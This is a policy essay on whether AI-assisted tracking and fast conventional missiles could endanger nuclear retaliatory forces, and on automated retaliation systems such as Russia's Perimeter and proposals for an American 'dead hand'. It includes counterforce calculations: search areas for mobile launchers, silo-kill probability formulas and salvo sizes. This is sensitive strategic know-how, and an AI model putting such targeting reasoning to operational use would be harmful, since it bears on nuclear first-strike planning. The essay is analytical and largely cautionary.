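Missile silos are in known locations, but mobile launchers and submarines are harder targets because they survive by hiding. Russia and China carry many of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and move between hiding places. Software might be able to pick out those trucks in satellite data, and a fast, accurate missile might then hit them before they moved on, without using a nuclear warhead. The attack would need both technologies, because the missile would have to be aimed using recent data and arrive before the truck moved.

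*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, adds that a government might be tempted to launch a conventional attack if it expected the victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its nuclear force.

### From a satellite image to a destroyed launcher

For each launcher, an attacker would have to find an object that might be one, identify it, track it until a missile arrives, hit it, and confirm the result.

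Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more data from satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures that can be used to train AI. But launcher crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, and hide in tunnels, beneath bridges or under netting. Radar satellites work through darkness and cloud, but they cannot detect a truck in a tunnel.

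Identifying launchers involves the same base-rate problem as missile warning. Suppose a region has a million lorries and 100 launchers, and a classifier recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries, so only about one detection in 11 would be real. Analysts could discard many of the mistakes if they had time, but decoys would be harder to discard because they are built to look and move like launchers.

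The attacker then has to track what it has found. If a satellite passes once an hour, a launcher can drive 60 kilometres between passes, so continuous tracking takes a large fleet of satellites, or other sensors to fill the gaps. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, lists several, including drones that circle for long periods outside enemy airspace and ground sensors that recognise vehicles by their sound and vibration. The defender could jam the links between the sensors or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

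Militaries have struggled to confirm that they have destroyed mobile missile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and pilots reported many successes. The US Air Force's own survey later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any, because the wrecks could have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors are much better now, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need to know within minutes whether its strikes had worked.

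The attacker destroys a launcher only if every step in the chain works. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, the attacker would destroy about 59 of 100 launchers. If each worked 99% of the time, about five launchers would survive, and each might carry a missile with several nuclear warheads. These estimates assume that failures are independent, which they might not be. For example, a spy inside the command network could reveal every launcher's location, or a jammed satellite link could protect them all.

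### Where a truck can be after 20 minutes

Suppose a launcher crew receives a warning as soon as the attacking missile takes off, and drives away at 60 kilometres per hour. After 20 minutes the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, or four-fifths the size of Greater London. The area grows with the time between the attacker's last known position for the truck and the missile's arrival.

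| Age of the last known position | How far the truck could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 km | 11,300 km² |
| 20 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 8 minutes | 8 km | 200 km² |
| 1 minute | 1 km | 3 km² |
| 3 seconds | 50 m | 0.008 km² |

If a conventional warhead could wreck a truck within 50 metres, covering the area the truck could reach in 20 minutes would take about 160,000 warheads. Winter-Levy says that unclassified studies mostly assume the attacker would bombard the area with nuclear warheads. If each of those could overturn a truck 3 kilometres away, about 45 would be enough, though more would be needed to fill the gaps between the circles they cover. AI could cut that number by shrinking the search area, so better tracking would help a nuclear first strike well before it made a conventional one possible.

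A conventional missile could hit a moving missile truck only if it received updated positions in flight or carried a sensor that could recognise the truck by itself. Both are difficult for a glider, because the hot gas around a very fast vehicle can interfere with radio signals and blind its sensors. The glider could slow down near the target to get a better view, but that would make it easier to shoot down.

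Speed helps the attacker a great deal, because the area the truck could be in grows with the square of the missile's flight time. A cruise missile flying 1,000 kilometres at 900 kilometres per hour would take 67 minutes, by which time the truck could be anywhere within 14,000 square kilometres. A missile that covered the distance in eight minutes would reduce that area to 200 square kilometres. A ballistic missile could do this about as well as a glider.

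The calculation overstates the launcher's chances of escape in some respects. Trucks of this size keep mostly to roads, and a remote valley may have only one road. If the warning takes ten minutes to reach the crew, the launcher can drive only 10 kilometres during a 20-minute missile flight, which cuts the area it could be in to a quarter. If the warning never arrives, a launcher parked under a net will still be there when the missile lands. But a truck that could drive at 90 kilometres per hour would more than double the area, and Winter-Levy gives faster launchers as an example of a cheap, low-technology defence.

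Kaushal's *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, considers what European countries could do with many fast missiles but limited reconnaissance. For that case, it lists static or nearly static targets, such as warning radars, air bases and missile stores. It leaves out mobile launchers because reconnaissance is limited, not because the missiles are too slow.

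### Silos

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker does not need to track them. The difficulty is getting a warhead close enough to damage a missile inside a reinforced underground tube.

Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it explodes within a lethal radius R, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

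1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

Nuclear weapons have a large lethal radius (R). Press gives two Minuteman warheads with a CEP of 120 metres a 96% chance of destroying a Russian silo, which implies an R of a little under 200 metres.

Conventional warheads have to land much closer to a silo than nuclear ones. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) modelled two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, whose warheads bury themselves in the ground before exploding. The explosion can disable a silo without breaking it open, by shaking the ground so violently that the shock absorbers fail to protect the missile inside. A single cruise missile would typically have well over a 90% chance of doing this. At a CEP of 3 metres, a 90% chance implies a lethal radius of about 5.5 metres. With that radius, the chance would fall to 57% at a CEP of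 5 metres, 19% at 10 metres and 2% at 30 metres.

The threat that conventional gliders pose to silos therefore depends mostly on their accuracy. In *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sanchez concluded that they could be about as effective against silos as nuclear ballistic missiles if they meet the ambitious accuracy goals for American weapons. With the accuracy already reported for hypersonic vehicles, they might still be that effective, but only if used in a way that would leave them highly vulnerable to missile defences. Nobody has publicly shown an American glider meeting the accuracy goals.

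Sanchez (2025) later pointed out in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* that the same analysis applies to accurate warheads on ballistic missiles, but the law treated these differently from gliders. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, counted ballistic missiles, including conventionally armed ones. The United States argued that the treaty didn't cover gliders because they don't follow a ballistic path for most of their flight. If a future treaty used the same rule, either side could add gliders able to destroy silos without breaking it.

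Snyder is more doubtful about gliders. It is unclear whether a glider could carry as much explosive as a cruise missile, which it would need to do to match one. It might instead destroy a silo by hitting the lid directly, but a layer of soil or a cage of wires could slow it down. Snyder also doubts that faster missiles are more destabilising than slow ones. This is a good point for silos in particular, because infra-red satellites detect a glider's rocket at launch and the defender can fire its own missiles while the glider is on its way. A low-flying cruise missile could arrive without warning, though it would take hours to reach silos deep inside Russia or China and would have to get past air defences.

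A large attack would also take many missiles. China has roughly 300 new silos. If every silo held a missile and the United States fired one weapon at each, with a 90% chance of success, about 30 missiles would survive. Firing two at each silo would leave about three, but it would take 600 accurate long-range weapons, and the United States is only now equipping its first Dark Eagle battery. From southern Japan, Dark Eagle could reach the easternmost of China's three desert silo fields, but not the other two.

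### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Winter-Levy writes that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

AI might help find submarines by combining traces that mean little on their own, such as faint sounds, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface, which radar satellites might detect. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry more sensors into more places, but most cannot operate for long or communicate far without revealing their position, and the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles. A navy can also mislead the search by playing recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

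A glider would be little use against a submarine on patrol, because the attacker would need torpedoes or depth charges from a nearby vessel or aircraft. Fast missiles are a greater threat to submarines in port, where satellites can photograph them. Most of Russia's missile submarines are usually in port, so accurate conventional missiles could threaten a large part of that fleet without any advance in underwater sensing.

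Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, compared Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines and noted that navies can use new sensors to protect these submarines as well as hunt them. Russia and China can place sensors in the waters near home where their submarines patrol to detect approaching hunters. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond.

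Weaker navies have had more trouble hiding their submarines. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Press says the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed it was. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough in tracking them could turn the safest part of a country's arsenal into the most vulnerable without the country noticing.

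China's position today is somewhat like the Soviet Union's. According to The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty*, the seas of South-East Asia are relatively shallow and enclosed by narrow straits, and the American and Japanese navies are highly skilled at hunting submarines. Longer-range missiles help China because submarines that can reach their targets from home waters do not have to pass through the straits. American submarines sail straight into the deep Pacific and Atlantic. Even so, Shanahan warns that if an adversary's AI could reliably locate them, the United States might become less confident that it could retaliate.

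### How much has changed?

The best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable comes from Press and his fellow political scientist Keir Lieber. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their research, they calculated that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by the time they wrote. They argued that better sensors were making hidden forces easier to find, just as better accuracy had made hardened ones easier to destroy. If so, cuts in nuclear weapons could make the remaining forces more vulnerable, because they reduce the number of targets without limiting the conventional weapons that might hit them.

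Two MIT physicists, Carr and MacDonald, replied in 2018 that improvements in many technologies did not mean a new era had begun. They wanted much stronger evidence before anyone gave up on arms reductions. Their objection is fair when applied to the argument about mobile forces. The silo calculation uses published formulas and measured accuracy, but nobody outside a few governments can calculate how many missile trucks or submarines an attacker could find.

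Press answers that sceptics assess each sensor separately, whereas forces hunting submarines combine them. American forces spent decades in peacetime learning Soviet submarines' routes, habits and radio schedules, and practised tracking them. An estimate based on how much ocean one sonar can cover would have made those submarines look much safer than they were.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold even though they accept that AI will make nuclear forces easier to track, because an attacker would have to destroy silos, trucks, submarines and bombers at almost the same time and could never rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Much of the disagreement is about how sure of success an attacker would have to be before striking. Some deterrence theorists think a small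 chance of losing a few cities would deter any rational government, while others want retaliation to be certain because they worry about leaders who are desperate or losing a war.

Both sides in that debate assume that defenders have time to adapt. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) questions this, arguing that by the mid-2030s a country with a large enough lead in AI could speed up its weapons research and make a disarming strike feasible. Pimpale's longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that this would take two to five years after the country gains such a lead, and expects the country to defeat each new countermeasure faster than the defender could produce another. This argument deserves more weight than it would have a few years ago because AI is already speeding up research.

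An attacker would have to build and deploy satellites, missiles and underwater vehicles in large numbers, which rivals would notice. The defender could respond with netting, tunnels and more trucks, none of which require AI. Software may pose the greater danger of surprise, because a government could train a better model to search data it already had without producing any new hardware for rivals to count.

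### Why a doubtful threat still matters

A country may change its behaviour without believing that its launchers are easy to find. The country in the earlier example would lose 100 if struck first and 80 if it struck first, so its threshold for striking first was 80%. Now suppose its leaders think there is a one-in-four chance that their new tracking system works, in which case they would lose only 20 by striking first. Their expected loss from striking first falls to 65 (a quarter of 20 plus three-quarters of 80), and the threshold falls to 65%. The rival can do the same calculation and will think an attack more likely, whether or not the system works.

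The rival's leaders also have a harder choice when a warning arrives. They may lose their means of retaliation if they wait and the attack is real, but they start a nuclear war if they launch and the alarm is false. Suppose they consider these outcomes equally bad. Let q be the chance that the warning is real and r the chance that a real attack would destroy their forces. Launching looks better when q × r is greater than 1 − q, or equivalently when q is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + r).

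If leaders put r at 5%, they would launch only on a warning that was more than 95% likely to be real. At 25%, the threshold would fall to 80%. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm from a single detector was 91% likely to be real. Leaders who trusted their launchers to survive would therefore wait, while leaders with moderate doubts would fire despite a 9% chance that the alarm was false. This result depends heavily on assuming that a mistaken nuclear war and the loss of their forces would be equally bad. If the leaders thought the war would be ten times worse, they would wait in both cases.

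Governments would probably act on such doubts long before any warning of an attack. They could keep more launchers on the road, fit warheads to missiles in peacetime, or plan to launch under attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* includes launch on warning and a lower threshold for nuclear use among the likely responses. China's new silos, warning satellites and apparent move towards launch under attack fit this pattern, though China may have other reasons for them. Press thinks a country can avoid launch on warning by having several kinds of forces. An attack on mobile launchers would take time, which would give the crews in the silos warning. A government with varied forces also has less need to assume the worst about an ambiguous signal. A country such as North Korea cannot afford such varied forces.

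### Acting "left of launch"

American officials use "left of launch" to mean destroying or disabling a missile before it takes off. The phrase comes from a timeline drawn from left to right. An Atlantic Council task force, led by a former Air Force secretary and a former Army secretary, urged the United States to field hypersonic strike weapons in substantial numbers so that it could defeat enemy weapons before and after launch. President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield also called for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch.

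The military case for attacking launchers is that one missile can destroy a launcher that would otherwise fire several times, while defenders may need two or more interceptors for every missile in flight. The task force had in mind the conventional missiles, radars and air defences that China and Russia would use to keep American forces at a distance.

Conventional and nuclear forces overlap because missiles such as China's DF-26 can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, an American campaign against DF-26 launchers would track the launch trucks with AI and hit them with fast missiles. It would destroy some nuclear launchers, even if unintentionally, and Chinese commanders would have to guess whether China's long-range launchers were next. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that the hunt for conventional mobile missiles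 is already spilling over into the nuclear field in this way.

There is little experience of attacks on a country's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan, which did not lead to nuclear use, hit infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. But a strike on a few sites is very different from a sustained campaign against launchers. In the 2026 war with Iran, American and Israeli forces used AI to follow moving targets. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, they could miss a launcher one day and look for it again the next without risking a nuclear attack on a city.

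### Gliders that protect retaliation

Gliders can also make a first strike less attractive. An attacker that destroyed most of an enemy's missiles might count on its missile defences to stop the rest. Press thinks this is becoming more realistic, partly because new American naval radars are about 35 times more sensitive than the ones they replace, so each ship can protect a much larger area.

Suppose ten nuclear warheads survive a first strike and the victim fires them at the United States, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for long-range missiles. If the defenders fire four at each warhead and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, they would stop about 94% of the warheads, so on average fewer than one would get through. But these interceptors hit their targets in space, and gliders spend most of their flight too low for them to reach. If the ten warheads were on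 gliders, perhaps all ten would arrive. An attacker who expected that would have much less reason to strike first. Russia presents its Avangard glider as an answer to American missile defences.

The argument is strongest for countries with small arsenals. Russia could overwhelm the 44 interceptors with ordinary warheads and decoys even after losing most of its force. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a shield costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Attackers can also get round a defence with decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors.

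Gliders are also vulnerable to defences. Shorter-range interceptors work inside the atmosphere and protect small areas such as bases or cities. Wright and Tracy find that to evade the best of these, a glider has to stay well above five times the speed of sound throughout its glide, which limits its range and payload. The planned American interceptors in low orbit would further weaken the case for gliders if they worked.

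## Could short warning times lead to automated or unauthorised launches?

A government that fears it could not respond to an attack in time has four broad ways to ensure retaliation. It can keep its forces on higher alert, give subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions (predelegation), build a system that retaliates automatically, or build forces that would survive an attack and let it wait before responding.

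| Choice | Effect on accidental use | Effect on unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|
| Higher alert | Raises the risk if leaders plan to fire before impact, because they have little time to expose a false alarm | Raises it somewhat, because crews handle more weapons that are ready to fire |
| Predelegation | Lowers it if leaders feel able to wait, but a subordinate may act on a false report | Raises it with every extra person who holds the authority and the codes |
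| Automatic retaliation | Depends on the trigger: much riskier if the system acts on a warning than if it waits for nuclear explosions | Removes the risk from launch crews, but adds the risk of tampering with the system |
| Forces that can wait | Lowers it | Little change, though a submarine cut off from home must still be able to fire |

Higher alert can encourage leaders to wait or allow them to launch quickly. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on Russian forces, explains that on high alert Russia's mobile launchers would leave their bases, its submarines would put to sea and crews would load nuclear weapons onto bombers. These steps make the forces harder to destroy, which gives leaders a reason to wait, though an enemy may take them for preparations to attack. Keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes allows leaders to launch without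 waiting. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), a post on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, counts launch on warning and high alert among the most significant sources of accidental risk.

### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners worried about decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can give an order. Western writers often use the names Perimeter and Dead Hand for everything the Soviet Union built against that danger. Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one of several systems for carrying a launch order to the missiles, according to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*

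When the warning system detects an attack, the leader can issue a preliminary command. This doesn't launch anything, but it connects the links through which a launch order would travel and allows command centres to act without the leader. The centres then wait for an order. If none comes, they can issue one with their own codes, but only if they have lost contact with the leadership and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

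Perimeter's command rockets would then take off and broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Surviving silo missiles could launch on this signal without any action by their crews. Later versions of Perimeter can also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers.

People still have a part in this process. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a 2009 *Wired* account in which, once the line to the General Staff went dead, authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

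### Relief from a doubtful warning

Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, told *Wired* that the system was "very, very nice" because it removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military (Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*). A leader who doubted a warning could issue the preliminary command and do nothing more. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and no missiles would launch, but if it was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader was dead.

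Leaders who are confident they could still retaliate after an attack can wait for a more certain warning. In the earlier example, if a system like Perimeter cut the chance of losing that ability from 25% to 5%, launching would make sense only if the warning were at least 95% likely to be real, up from 80%.

The strongest evidence that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked for its Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) published notes he had written in the margins of Podvig's book, which say the order to retaliate could go out only after the first explosions. Soviet leaders had little choice, because their radars could not confirm a satellite warning early enough for them to decide. Podvig infers that the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous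 than most people think, since nobody would have launched on an alert alone.

Podvig's book had described launch on warning as the main Soviet option, and Blair thought so too. Podvig now attributes this partly to his use of borrowed American terms. Khromov was well placed to know, but his notes are one man's account of the Soviet period. Podvig says outsiders don't really know whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option today, although he sees no reason for the basic principles to have changed.

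The design also has weak points. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whoever caused it, could destroy the leadership's communications and set off the explosion sensors at the same time. If the leader had already issued the preliminary command because of a crisis, the officers in the bunker would be the only remaining check. Yarynich described a case in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error.

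### Does Perimeter work automatically?

Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version. Once someone had activated it, the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a set time. Planners rejected this because they might not have been able to stop the process after a false signal. A Soviet document from 1985 criticised the lack of attention to an automatic mode, but supported switching it on only in a crisis.

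In September 2026 *The Sunday Times* reported that Russia had revived its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system, as did the Danish organisation Danwatch in *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that worked with them, published its own story and did not call the work a reactivation. The reporters went through about 2.5 million documents on a command post called Object 1335, inside a mountain in the Urals. They calculated that contractors had bought some 20,000 tonnes of steel for it and used 361 kilometres of cable in 2020 alone. One Russian officer wrote that the command post went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*.

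There is good evidence that the system has had a large upgrade, but poor evidence that it was revived. Podvig points out that nobody ever switched it off. A poster about the unit's history, which the Dossier Center published, dates the start of construction to 1982 and describes work continuing to the present. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) also noted a reported test of a new command missile, the Sirena-M, that June.

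Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the post can now work in both an "automated" mode, in which an operator turns the key, and an "automatic" mode, in which the equipment does. Podvig replies that the 1980s system could do this too, and that the difference matters little at a reserve command post, because an operator deep in a mountain who turns a key when a red light comes on adds hardly any judgement of their own. This argument is persuasive if the operator has lost all contact with the outside and has no other evidence to weigh.

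Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the process, where people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. In the United States, the equivalent stage is the assessment of the warning. People at this stage can still compare sources and ask questions, so replacing them, or training them to act mechanically, would remove a check that has worked before.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

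In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that the United States may need an automated response system of its own because glide vehicles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to decide. They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or it could place missiles near its enemies' borders to shorten their decision time too and push them towards arms control.

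Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from a list the president had approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged AI's many failings and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose.

They described the idea in more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the chosen response during a real alert. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy. It would then match an incoming attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response. Several algorithms of different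 designs would have to agree at each step, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

Manual mode has merit because presidents rarely practise for this decision, and one who had thought about the options in peacetime would depend less on whatever the briefing officer offered. Manual mode would also need little AI.

In automatic mode, the American system would act on warning of incoming weapons, so a convincing false alarm could start a war. Perimeter was designed to avoid this basic flaw by waiting for nuclear explosions. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but not a simulation that leaked into the live data, as happened in November 1979, because all the algorithms would be analysing the same false data.

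Luke O'Brien, an American weapons analyst, replied within weeks in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), rejecting the claim that Russia's new weapons had changed the strategic balance. He went too far in writing that gliders give leaders more time than ballistic missiles do, because over 8,500 kilometres a glider arrives about two minutes sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc. But he was right that submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades, and that Russia's Poseidon torpedo could not reach a command post as far inland as Nebraska.

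O'Brien's better argument is that the system would have to act on unreliable data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, but a Go program always has the correct position of every piece. In a war, an enemy would feed false information to some American sensors and destroy others. If engineers made the system tolerant enough to ignore such disruption, it might also fail to respond to a real attack.

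O'Brien listed cheaper ways to keep a president in command, such as more mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. He also suggested giving submarines a "letter of last resort", as Britain does. The prime minister writes instructions that the submarine's captain opens only if the government appears to be gone. This is a form of predelegation, but nobody has to act within minutes.

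Few specialists have taken up the proposal. Hruby and Miller call automated retaliation "highly risky" and want states to avoid it, although they see benefits in other nuclear uses of AI. Peters, who wants planners to use language models, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire argues for AI throughout warning and detection but insists that the president must decide whether to begin a nuclear war. He assumes that once nuclear weapons are flying, people will delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them to AI.

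AI Frontiers argues that the debate is misplaced because no leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would give up the decision to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. The Soviet record partly supports this argument, since Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic launch system. But Soviet leaders did accept a system that could launch without them, because they feared a decapitation strike more than losing control. A leader in a severe crisis might make the same choice.

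### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent into backing down. A nuclear-armed opponent may assume a threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. If a computer would carry out the threat regardless, the opponent can no longer count on the leader having second thoughts. Russian officials already use Perimeter's reputation in this way. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump of the "Dead Hand", and Trump replied by ordering two nuclear submarines to new positions, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*.

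Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. Each describes a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

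The first two experiments tested members of the public and randomly assigned each person to one version. The second used milder wording and dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The third used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament. There were too few of them to split into groups, so each read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
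|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for intervening | Yes | Same direction, but too uncertain to rule out chance | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental Russian use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, the share of participants strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. Support for intervening was still between 42% and 47%, so automation made the threat more effective but not reliable. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or change views on nuclear disarmament, which suggests that a government making such a threat would face less political backlash than the researchers had expected.

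The MPs' answers are harder to interpret because they became less willing to intervene although they did not think nuclear use any more likely. The difference amounts to about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or that they expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily. Alternatively, MPs who saw both versions side by side may have guessed what the study was about.

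Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a wider audience, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This overstates their results, because only the first experiment clearly found both effects. Their warning that some leaders may be tempted to make such threats is better supported. Respondents also knew for certain that the threat was automated, whereas a real government could not easily confirm that a computer controlled another country's missiles.

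If a government did automate a threat of this kind, the risk of accidental use would be much higher than with a system that launches only after detecting nuclear explosions. Strike aircraft take off every day and short-range missiles are common in war, so a sensor that had to recognise "the first sign" of a NATO attack would have far more chances to make a mistake.

### Locks, keys and predelegation

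Unauthorised use requires a person with the physical means to fire a weapon and a reason to ignore the rules. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, explains in the ChinaTalk discussion that designers try to make sure a weapon always works when a leader orders its use and never works otherwise. These aims conflict because any lock that stops a rogue officer might also block a valid order.

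Coded locks disable a weapon until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe that other countries' troops might have seized. The locks help only if people use them properly. Blair, who served on a Minuteman launch crew in the 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command set the missiles' codes to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

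Two-person rules prevent anyone from launching alone. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. Normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. The Soviet system applied a similar rule to its top leaders. A launch order could pass only after the warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a leader who wanted to strike first would have needed the defence minister to join in ordering officers to generate that signal by hand. The American president can order a launch without another official's agreement.

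Suppose anyone able to order a launch had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing so wrongly. If two such people had to agree and their errors were independent, the chance would be 1 in 100 million. In practice it would be higher, because two officers in the same bunker get the same messages and feel the same pressure. Two-person rules work well against one unstable or malicious officer, but they offer little protection against an order that both officers sincerely believe. An American headquarters once created this danger by re-sending an exercise order as a real one.

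Predelegation removes much of this protection, because commanders who may have to act after Washington has been destroyed need the codes to the locks, or a quick way to get them. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders such authority in the late 1950s. Blair (1993) urged the government to revoke any such authority that remained, take all nuclear forces off alert and store warheads apart from their missiles. On the figures above, adding ten commanders who could each act alone would raise the yearly chance of a wrongful order from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. But a president who knew that others could retaliate would have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Which effect is larger depends on how often such warnings reach the president and how carefully the commanders are chosen, trained and paired.

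A commander who misreads a crisis and launches under predelegated authority would technically be authorised to do so, even if the president would have forbidden the launch.

### Forged orders and false reports

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a war game with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command was vulnerable to a cyber attack. Fear of this weakness did not make the players strike first, but it did encourage some of them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate their response. An intruder might therefore raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use just by making a government doubt its communications, without sending a false order.

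A convincing imitation of a president's voice would not be enough to send a false launch order, because launch crews check orders against codes. AI can help intruders find software flaws, which matters more as engineers replace old isolated equipment with modern networks, but it can also help defenders find and repair those flaws first. No public evidence shows which side gains more in nuclear systems.

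The information leaders use to decide whether to launch is less well protected than the launch order itself. A forged video or a false report of an explosion could frighten a leader, and AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Predelegation would make such forgeries more dangerous, because a commander who has authority to act when contact with the capital fails may have nobody to ask whether a report is true, while a president can ask several agencies.

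AI monitoring could in principle reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch by flagging unusual messages, or staff who try to reach systems they have no reason to use. Such software would be safest if it only alerted staff to check. If it could block messages by itself, it might stop a valid order during an attack, when messages would look very different from the peacetime ones it was trained on.

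### Missile defence in the first minutes

Military commanders already accept automation in missile defence, where the alternative may be to do nothing. A Russian news site, www1.ru (2024), quotes a military commentator as saying that computers automatically launch the interceptors around Moscow once the warning system classifies an attack as real. The source is weak, but short flight times make the claim plausible. If true, it would matter a great deal, because the Soviet Union designed those interceptors to carry nuclear warheads and Western analysts think they still do.

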